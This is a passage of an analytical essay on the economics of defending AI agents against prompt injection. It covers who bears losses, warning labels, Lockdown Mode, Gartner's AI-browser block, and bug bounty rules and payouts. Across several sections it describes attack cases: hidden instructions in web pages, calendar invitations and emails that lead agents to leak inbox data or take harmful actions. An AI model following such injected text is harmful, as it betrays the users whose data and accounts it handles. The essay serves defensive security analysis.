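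Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubts that any version could stop an agent from fetching a malicious package that a project's own instructions present as a normal part of running the tests. He would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Sandboxes partly do this, but SC World reports that they are often optional, including in Claude Code, and that companies' trials of agents have failed when the agents were too restricted to be useful.

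Making a defence optional makes sense when its drawbacks and the risks it reduces differ widely between users. Lockdown Mode removes live browsing and Deep Research, so it would be a poor choice for someone who mainly asks for recipes. But if a leak would cost an executive $2 million, the same e and Δp give a benefit of $1 a task instead of $0.001. Attackers are also more likely to target the executive, which raises e. However, people who would benefit from an optional defence may not know about it or may not realise they are targets.

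A developer can also ship a risky feature with a warning. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. One is network access in Codex, which lets the coding agent look up documentation online, for example. The label appears on the settings screen where a user grants that access, with an explanation of what will change, what risks may follow and when the access is appropriate.

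OpenAI says it will remove the label from a feature once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". The announcement doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or require an outside test, so the decision depends on OpenAI's judgement. Users won't be able to tell from a label's removal how much safer the feature has become.

A label takes very little effort to add and removes no features, but it doesn't make the model or the software around it any harder to attack. It reduces losses only if users respond to it, for instance by turning on network access only for projects that contain nothing private.

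### Can users judge the risk?

OpenAI argues that some users may be comfortable with these risks, and that people should be able to decide whether and how to use the features, especially with private data. There is a good case for this, because users know things that OpenAI doesn't, such as whether a project is a hobby or a client's payroll system, and how much they need the agent to go online. If OpenAI removed the features for everyone, people with little to lose would give up something useful for almost no benefit.

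The objection is that users can't make the comparison that the rule requires. They can't learn from the phrase "Elevated Risk" how often agents meet attacks or how many succeed, and even researchers can only guess at the frequency. Users won't learn much from experience either, since about 70 per cent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. Someone who uses a labelled feature for a year without noticing a problem may conclude that the warning was exaggerated, even if an attack succeeded. The user's choice may also affect people who never saw the label, such as those whose messages are in the user's inbox.

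The objection is convincing for the attack success rate, which the developer can measure and the user can't, but weaker for questions about the user's own work. The Codex settings screen also lets developers using Codex list the domains the agent may contact and restrict the kinds of request it may send. These controls are a better model for informed choice than the label, because a developer who can't estimate the chance of an injection may still know that a task needs only one documentation site.

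## What makes developers invest more or less in these defences?

The expected-loss rule includes a defence's benefits and drawbacks for everyone it affects. A developer has reason to count only those that affect the company, so it can reach the opposite conclusion about whether to build the defence.

Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* illustrates this problem with cash machine fraud. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

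Anderson, a Cambridge professor who helped found the field of information security economics, states its central idea in *The Threat*: "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, things break".

### A developer that bears a tenth of the loss

In the earlier hypothetical example, asking the user to confirm a risky action prevented an average of $0.10 in losses and cost $0.042 of the user's time. Suppose the developer bears only 10 per cent of the losses, through refunds and departing customers. It then gains $0.01 from each confirmation. If the interruptions also put people off the product, and the developer loses the full $0.042 in business, each confirmation leaves it $0.032 worse off. The developer would remove the confirmation, even though it prevents more in losses than it costs in users' time.

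Let s be the share of the loss that the developer bears, and f the share of the friction. The developer gains from asking if:

s × $0.10 > f × $0.042

If the developer bears the full cost of friction (f = 1), it gains from asking only if it also bears more than 42 per cent of the losses. If it bears 10 per cent of each, it gains $0.01 at a cost of $0.0042, so it should ask. Bearing a small share of the losses is therefore not enough to make a developer underinvest, but it can underinvest when it bears a larger share of the friction than of the losses. That seems likely for an AI assistant, because users notice every interruption, while a leak is rare and its victim may never trace it to the product.

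Some losses fall on people who don't use the product. Anderson reports the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers but would hardly spend $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon. Varian proposed charging the operators of the networks that such attacks came from, since they could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves. Self-spreading injections create the same incentive problem, because a user who stops one mainly protects colleagues. For email assistants, the nearest equivalent to Varian's proposal would be to charge the provider, which can change the harness for every user at once.

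### Model maker, application developer and customer

Often one company makes the model, another builds the application and a third uses it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model maker could build a defence that costs $0.02 per risky action and prevents $0.10 of losses. The maker bears 10 per cent of those losses, the application developer 30 per cent and the customer 60 per cent.

| Party | Gain from the defence | What the party can do |
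|---|---|---|
| Model maker | $0.01 | Build it for $0.02 |
| Application developer | $0.03 | Build an equivalent around the model for $0.042 |
| Customer | $0.06 | Change neither product |

Neither company builds the defence, although it would prevent losses worth five times its cost. The customer could solve the problem by paying the model maker an extra $0.02, but only if the customer could tell that the defence existed and worked.

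Microsoft's bug bounty rules, which define the flaws it will pay outsiders to report, show how companies divide responsibility for them. The rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot, as applied at a hacking event in early 2026, excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version, asks researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. Both rules are reasonable, since Microsoft can't directly repair somebody else's agent or model. But a harmful injection usually needs both a model that follows it and an application that gives the model a dangerous tool, so the model's developer and the application's developer can each hold the other responsible.

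A company that makes both models and products is less able to blame another company for security failures, and it keeps more of the benefit of preventing them. Anthropic says that because it develops models and products, it faces the security problems of agents "across the full stack". It can respond to an attack on Claude Code with whichever is cheapest of retraining the model, updating the probes or changing the permissions. However, it still doesn't bear all of its customers' losses.

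### Buyers who can't see what they are paying for

Anderson and his colleague Tyler Moore doubted that customers reward well-defended software by choosing it over other products. In a passage that TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) reproduces, they argue that developers get no reward for making their code stronger, because most users can't judge how secure a product is.

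Anderson explains the mechanism with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. A town has 100 good cars for sale worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think a car is equally likely to be good or bad will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't accept that, so only the bad cars stay on the market, and the price falls to $1,000 once buyers realise this.

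Two competing email assistants could both summarise the inbox well and advertise several layers of protection, even though one developer has paid for a system that checks every outgoing web address and the other has added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to be careful. A buyer who can't tell them apart will take the cheaper one, or the one that interrupts less.

The comparison with cars isn't exact, because a seller knows whether a car is bad, but a developer knows only how its product performed against the attacks it tried. Even an honest developer may therefore overstate how secure its product is. Publishing more information helps only if the tests behind it are good.

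Anderson argues that it matters who pays for those tests. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating secure computer systems, the government tested products that it planned to rely on. A later European scheme had the vendor pay for the evaluation, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement. This gave vendors a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the Common Criteria approach unsatisfactory in all of them.

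Most figures on prompt injection come from developers or from testers they hired, such as Trajectory Labs, so developers can choose which tests to commission and which results to publish. The figures may still be accurate, and Anthropic has published some that reflect badly on its own products, including the test in which its older browser safeguards stopped hardly any attacks. As an alternative, Anderson mentions the insurance industry's laboratories, which test equipment for the insurers that will have to pay if it fails. Large customers of AI agents could jointly fund tests in a similar way.

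### Rivalry over attack rates

Developers can compete over published test results, even imperfect ones. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 compares the model's prompt-injection results with those of named OpenAI and Meta models. OpenAI's card for Astra includes a result from Gray Swan's attacks in a similar format, which its card for GPT-5.5 did not have. Rivalry may have prompted these choices, but this is an inference. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also helped run Gray Swan's competition, so a shared wish for better tests could also explain them.

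If rivalry does drive spending, developers will favour defences that lower their published attack success rates. Most of the rates that can be compared across developers measure the model alone, so a developer can improve its score by training the model to resist more attacks. A sandbox or a limit on whom the product can send information to might prevent more harm but wouldn't change that score. Tests of complete products do measure the effect of such controls. Trajectory Labs found that attacks on Codex succeeded about a third as often in Auto-review mode as in Full Access mode, so a customer who saw those figures could give OpenAI credit for a control outside the model.

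### What enterprise buyers can demand

Unlike individual users, a company's administrators can refuse a product on behalf of thousands of people. In December 2025 the advisory firm Gartner told them to block AI browsers, in a report called *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes the firm's advice that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

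Prompt injection was only one of Gartner's reasons for advising organisations to block AI browsers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, the report also warned that agents might reason badly, book the wrong flights or give up passwords on a phishing site. Employees might have the browser complete their compulsory security training, and private company data would go to the AI provider's servers. Better defences against injection would solve only some of these problems. Gartner expected mistaken actions to remain a concern, and thought that organisations with a low tolerance for risk might have to keep the block for longer.

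Gartner also said that the default settings of AI browsers "prioritize user experience over security". This is an outside firm's judgement, not a developer's admission, but it is what one would expect from a developer that bears most of the friction caused by defences and little of the loss caused by attacks.

Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a security training company, agreed about the defaults but objected that blanket bans are rarely sustainable. He preferred assessing the AI service behind each browser. This would also give developers a better incentive, because a company can reward the safest browser only if it doesn't block them all. But a block is simpler, and an organisation without the staff to assess each browser may have no good alternative.

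The University of Hong Kong's *Gartner* (2025), a notice posted on one of its websites on 16 December, passed on Gartner's advice against allowing AI browsers, though it doesn't show that the university blocked anything. Such advice may also change what a cautious manager does. Anderson observed that managers often buy inferior products from well-known suppliers because nobody gets fired for it. A manager who allowed an AI browser against Gartner's advice would find a breach harder to explain, even if the browser came from a well-known supplier such as Google.

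Parker says Google built Chrome's defences because billions of people trust Chrome to keep them safe by default and because indirect injection is the main new threat to agentic browsers. Google described the defences on 8 December 2025, too close to Gartner's report for its advice to have prompted the design.

Google has since used the defences as a selling point. Google Cloud tells business customers that Google tests Chrome with automated attacks and that the browsing history marks pages that an agent opened. This suggests that Google expects corporate buyers to care about security, but it doesn't establish that their demands led Google to build the defences.

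OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to organisations nearly four months before it began extending the mode to personal accounts. OpenAI's stated reason, that the mode suits a small group at unusual risk, fits the facts better than a commercial motive Anderson describes. Companies often hold back something from a cheap service, even if it would cost little to provide, so that customers who can afford the expensive one will pay for it. That motive could produce such a gap, but the later release to personal accounts counts against it here.

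### Incidents that customers never hear about

Public reports of a flaw lead to repairs. Microsoft and OpenAI restricted image loading after Johann Rehberger's reports, and Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. Companies have a reason to make such repairs even if they don't bear the victims' losses, because a publicised flaw threatens their own sales.

That pressure is weaker if customers don't find out about flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that the three companies paid researchers for finding injection flaws in their agents but did not publicise the flaws. The vendors affected by Plugin4Shell had published no security advisories when researchers disclosed it.

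Companies have a good reason to stay quiet about a flaw before they repair it, since publicity could help attackers. That reason mostly disappears once customers have the repair, and an account of what went wrong would help them judge the product. A company may still stay quiet to protect its reputation, or because it regards the flaw as routine. The Next Web's report doesn't establish the reason for the silence it documents.

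An incident also does less commercial damage if every competitor has the same weakness. In January 2026, researchers showed that hidden instructions in calendar invitations could manipulate Gemini, and within days others described an attack on Microsoft Copilot. The Next Web cites a review of 78 studies, published the same month, in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable. A customer who left one product over an injection would have had no clearly safer product to switch to. Models now differ much more in how vulnerable they are, at least on Gray Swan's tests, so a developer could lose more customers over an incident than it would have then.

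### Defences that users don't notice

Developers want to sell agents that work for long periods without supervision. This gives them a reason to remove confirmation prompts, but also to invest in other defences that can replace those prompts.

The motive for investing in these defences is best documented for auto mode, which Anthropic introduced to replace approval prompts. The change gave customers fewer interruptions and Anthropic a product that could do more on its own. Anthropic pays to run auto mode's classifier on individual and Team plans.

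OpenAI's spending on GPT-Red is also consistent with this motive. Hardening the model adds no prompts and removes no features, so OpenAI can give it to everyone by default. Lockdown Mode removes features, and OpenAI leaves it off by default. Developers seem most willing to spend on defences that don't inconvenience users. However, no company has described its spending this way, and developers may also favour these defences because protecting everyone by default can be a better investment than an option few people switch on.

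Google released only part of Agent Origin Sets at first out of the same concern for usefulness. Users may turn off a strict control that ships too early, so a developer can delay one for a time and still take security seriously.

Defences can also make work harder for people who build add-ons. Anderson argues that the owner of a software platform has to attract other developers, and that compulsory security would make their work harder and the platform less valuable. He says this is why early versions of Windows had little security and let applications bypass it. Companies that sell AI agents face a similar choice over connectors and plugins. Convenience for developers may explain why Microsoft's Agent Framework trusts unlabelled tools by default.

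### Shipping first

Anderson explains why companies release insecure products early without assuming that anyone is careless. Some products become more useful as more people adopt them, cost a lot to develop but little to copy, and are hard to switch away from. One company may take nearly the whole market for such a product, so being early matters more than being secure. Anderson sums up the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and calls it perfectly rational in these markets.

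AI agents fit this description only partly. Training a model is expensive, and a company that has connected its files to one agent and written rules for it will find switching inconvenient. But running an agent also requires expensive computation for every task, and a programmer can often try a rival agent on the same project the same day. An early developer therefore has an advantage, but it can't count on keeping customers who come to distrust its product.

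Some products shipped before their defences were complete, including the OpenAI apps that lacked a check on web addresses. Haste is one possible explanation, but if Rehberger is right that some developers didn't know about the check, the company needs better internal coordination rather than a slower release.

Developers also have less commercial incentive to fix a product they are retiring. Repairing the plugin flaw in Gemini CLI, which Google is retiring, would have protected the remaining users but done little for future sales.

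### Warnings and the burden of proof

A disclaimer is the cheapest response. Examples include Google's help page for auto browse, which holds users responsible for what Gemini does, and OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels. In the terms of the earlier example, a warning may reduce s, the developer's share of the loss, without reducing the loss itself. If so, the developer also gains less from any further defence.

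That argument is about the effect of warnings, and the companies may have better motives for giving them. Telling people about a risk is better than hiding it. A help page also doesn't settle who would have to pay if a customer sued.

The cash-machine cases suggest that much would depend on who had to prove what. Suppose an injection makes an agent buy something from the user's account. A user who had to prove that they didn't intend the purchase would be in much the same position as the British bank customer. A record of the agent's actions, such as the marks in Chrome's history, would help, but it would show only that the agent had opened the shop's page. The user would still need evidence that a stranger's text had led it there. The developer is better placed to keep that evidence because it controls the harness that assembled the model's input.

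### Which injections earn a bounty

Bug bounty rules also show which injections a developer considers its responsibility to fix. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all pay for reports of some indirect injections and exclude most attacks that only change what a model says to the attacker.

| Programme | Injections that qualify | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Third-party text that makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive data, at least half the time | $7,500 |
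| Google's AI bounty | Attacks that change a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Google's AI bounty | Attacks that send out sensitive data | $15,000 |
| Google's Chrome bounty | Indirect injections that breach the agent's security boundaries | $20,000 |
| Microsoft's consumer Copilot bounty | Injections that affect the security of someone other than the attacker | $8,000 under "inference manipulation" |

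OpenAI (2026) launched its bug bounty programme in March and wrote the clearest rule, which lists prompt injection by name. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum payment, which is for serious, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations for fixing them. The programme covers Atlas, Codex and connected services but excludes jailbreaks.

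The requirement that an attack work half the time makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. For example, an injection that works 40 per cent of the time doesn't qualify. If attempts were independent, someone who sent it twice to the same user would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.6²), and someone who sent it once to each of 1,000 users would hijack about 400 assistants. The email attack on ChatGPT that researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing, so it would only just have met the requirement.

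Google's bug bounty rules seem to exclude prompt injections only when they do nothing more than produce unwanted text. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that prompt injections and jailbreaks were out of scope. But the qualifying bugs listed in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include an indirect injection that unlocks a door through Google Home and one that emails the attacker a summary of the victim's inbox. In Chrome, an attack can also qualify if it acts without the required confirmation or bypasses a mitigation that should have stopped it, according to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025). Rewards for bypassing a mitigation let researchers earn money by showing that one layer has failed.

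Anthropic runs separate programmes for security vulnerabilities and model safety. In May, it directed all reports of security vulnerabilities to its bug bounty and closed its older disclosure programme to new submissions (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get forbidden answers whatever the question. Hijacking a user's agent is a different problem, so a researcher who managed it would have to report it elsewhere.

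### What the prices reveal

Microsoft pays up to $20,000 for an SQL injection in Copilot but $8,000 for a prompt injection in the category it calls inference manipulation. Its 2024 severity guide nevertheless rates a prompt injection as critical if it steals another user's data without the victim doing anything. A prompt injection report that also qualifies as information disclosure can earn up to $12,000, because Microsoft pays the highest award that applies.

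Microsoft has also cut its maximum reward for reports of inference manipulation. In December 2024, it offered up to $30,000, nearly four times the current maximum. However, the current rules pay up to $1,000 for moderate flaws, which previously earned nothing, and Microsoft has offered a bonus for prompt injections at one of its live hacking events.

The size of a bounty depends partly on how easy the flaws are to find, so Microsoft's cut doesn't necessarily mean it cares less about prompt injection. In 2026 Google cut many of its standard payments for Chrome bugs, some to a tenth of their former level. SecurityWeek reported that Google was also ending certain bonuses after a surge in submissions produced with AI. Google still expected its total payments to rise. Microsoft may likewise be paying less for each injection because it receives more reports of them, though its rules give no reason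 for the cut.

According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the company paid more than $17 million in bounties that year. Its first hacking event devoted to AI brought in over 70 reports and paid over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 a report. An event on its cloud services paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each. Both averages cover many kinds of flaw, and the cloud average may be higher because the flaws were more serious.

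Even the highest bounties for an injection are small compared with the losses it could cause. In the earlier example of an assistant with 10 million tasks a day, wording that always worked caused $200,000 of losses in a day. Bounties may be small partly because the developer wouldn't bear most of that loss. They also don't have to match what a criminal could earn, because many researchers want recognition as well as money and don't intend to break the law.

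Anderson gives a statistical reason for paying outsiders to look for flaws. In his example, a product has 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of 1 billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, and so has probably not found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10 per cent, but his own figures imply a tenth of that.) Different people find different flaws, so a company with a strong automated attacker can still learn from people who test the product in other ways.

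By the same calculation, paying for flaws one at a time won't make such a product safe. Anderson's solutions include a single repair that removes a whole class of bugs, and a critical part small enough to check completely. For prompt injection, the closest equivalents are controls such as an address check or a sandbox, which block a harmful action regardless of the wording that led to it.

Bug bounties do little to fund these defences. OpenAI rewards reports that come with recommended fixes, which are easier to suggest for a gap in a filter than for a weakness shared by every language model. Microsoft says it doesn't usually give awards for reports about a pattern for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. This avoids paying repeatedly for one underlying problem, but if the mitigation takes years, outsiders have little reason to look for new examples in the meantime.
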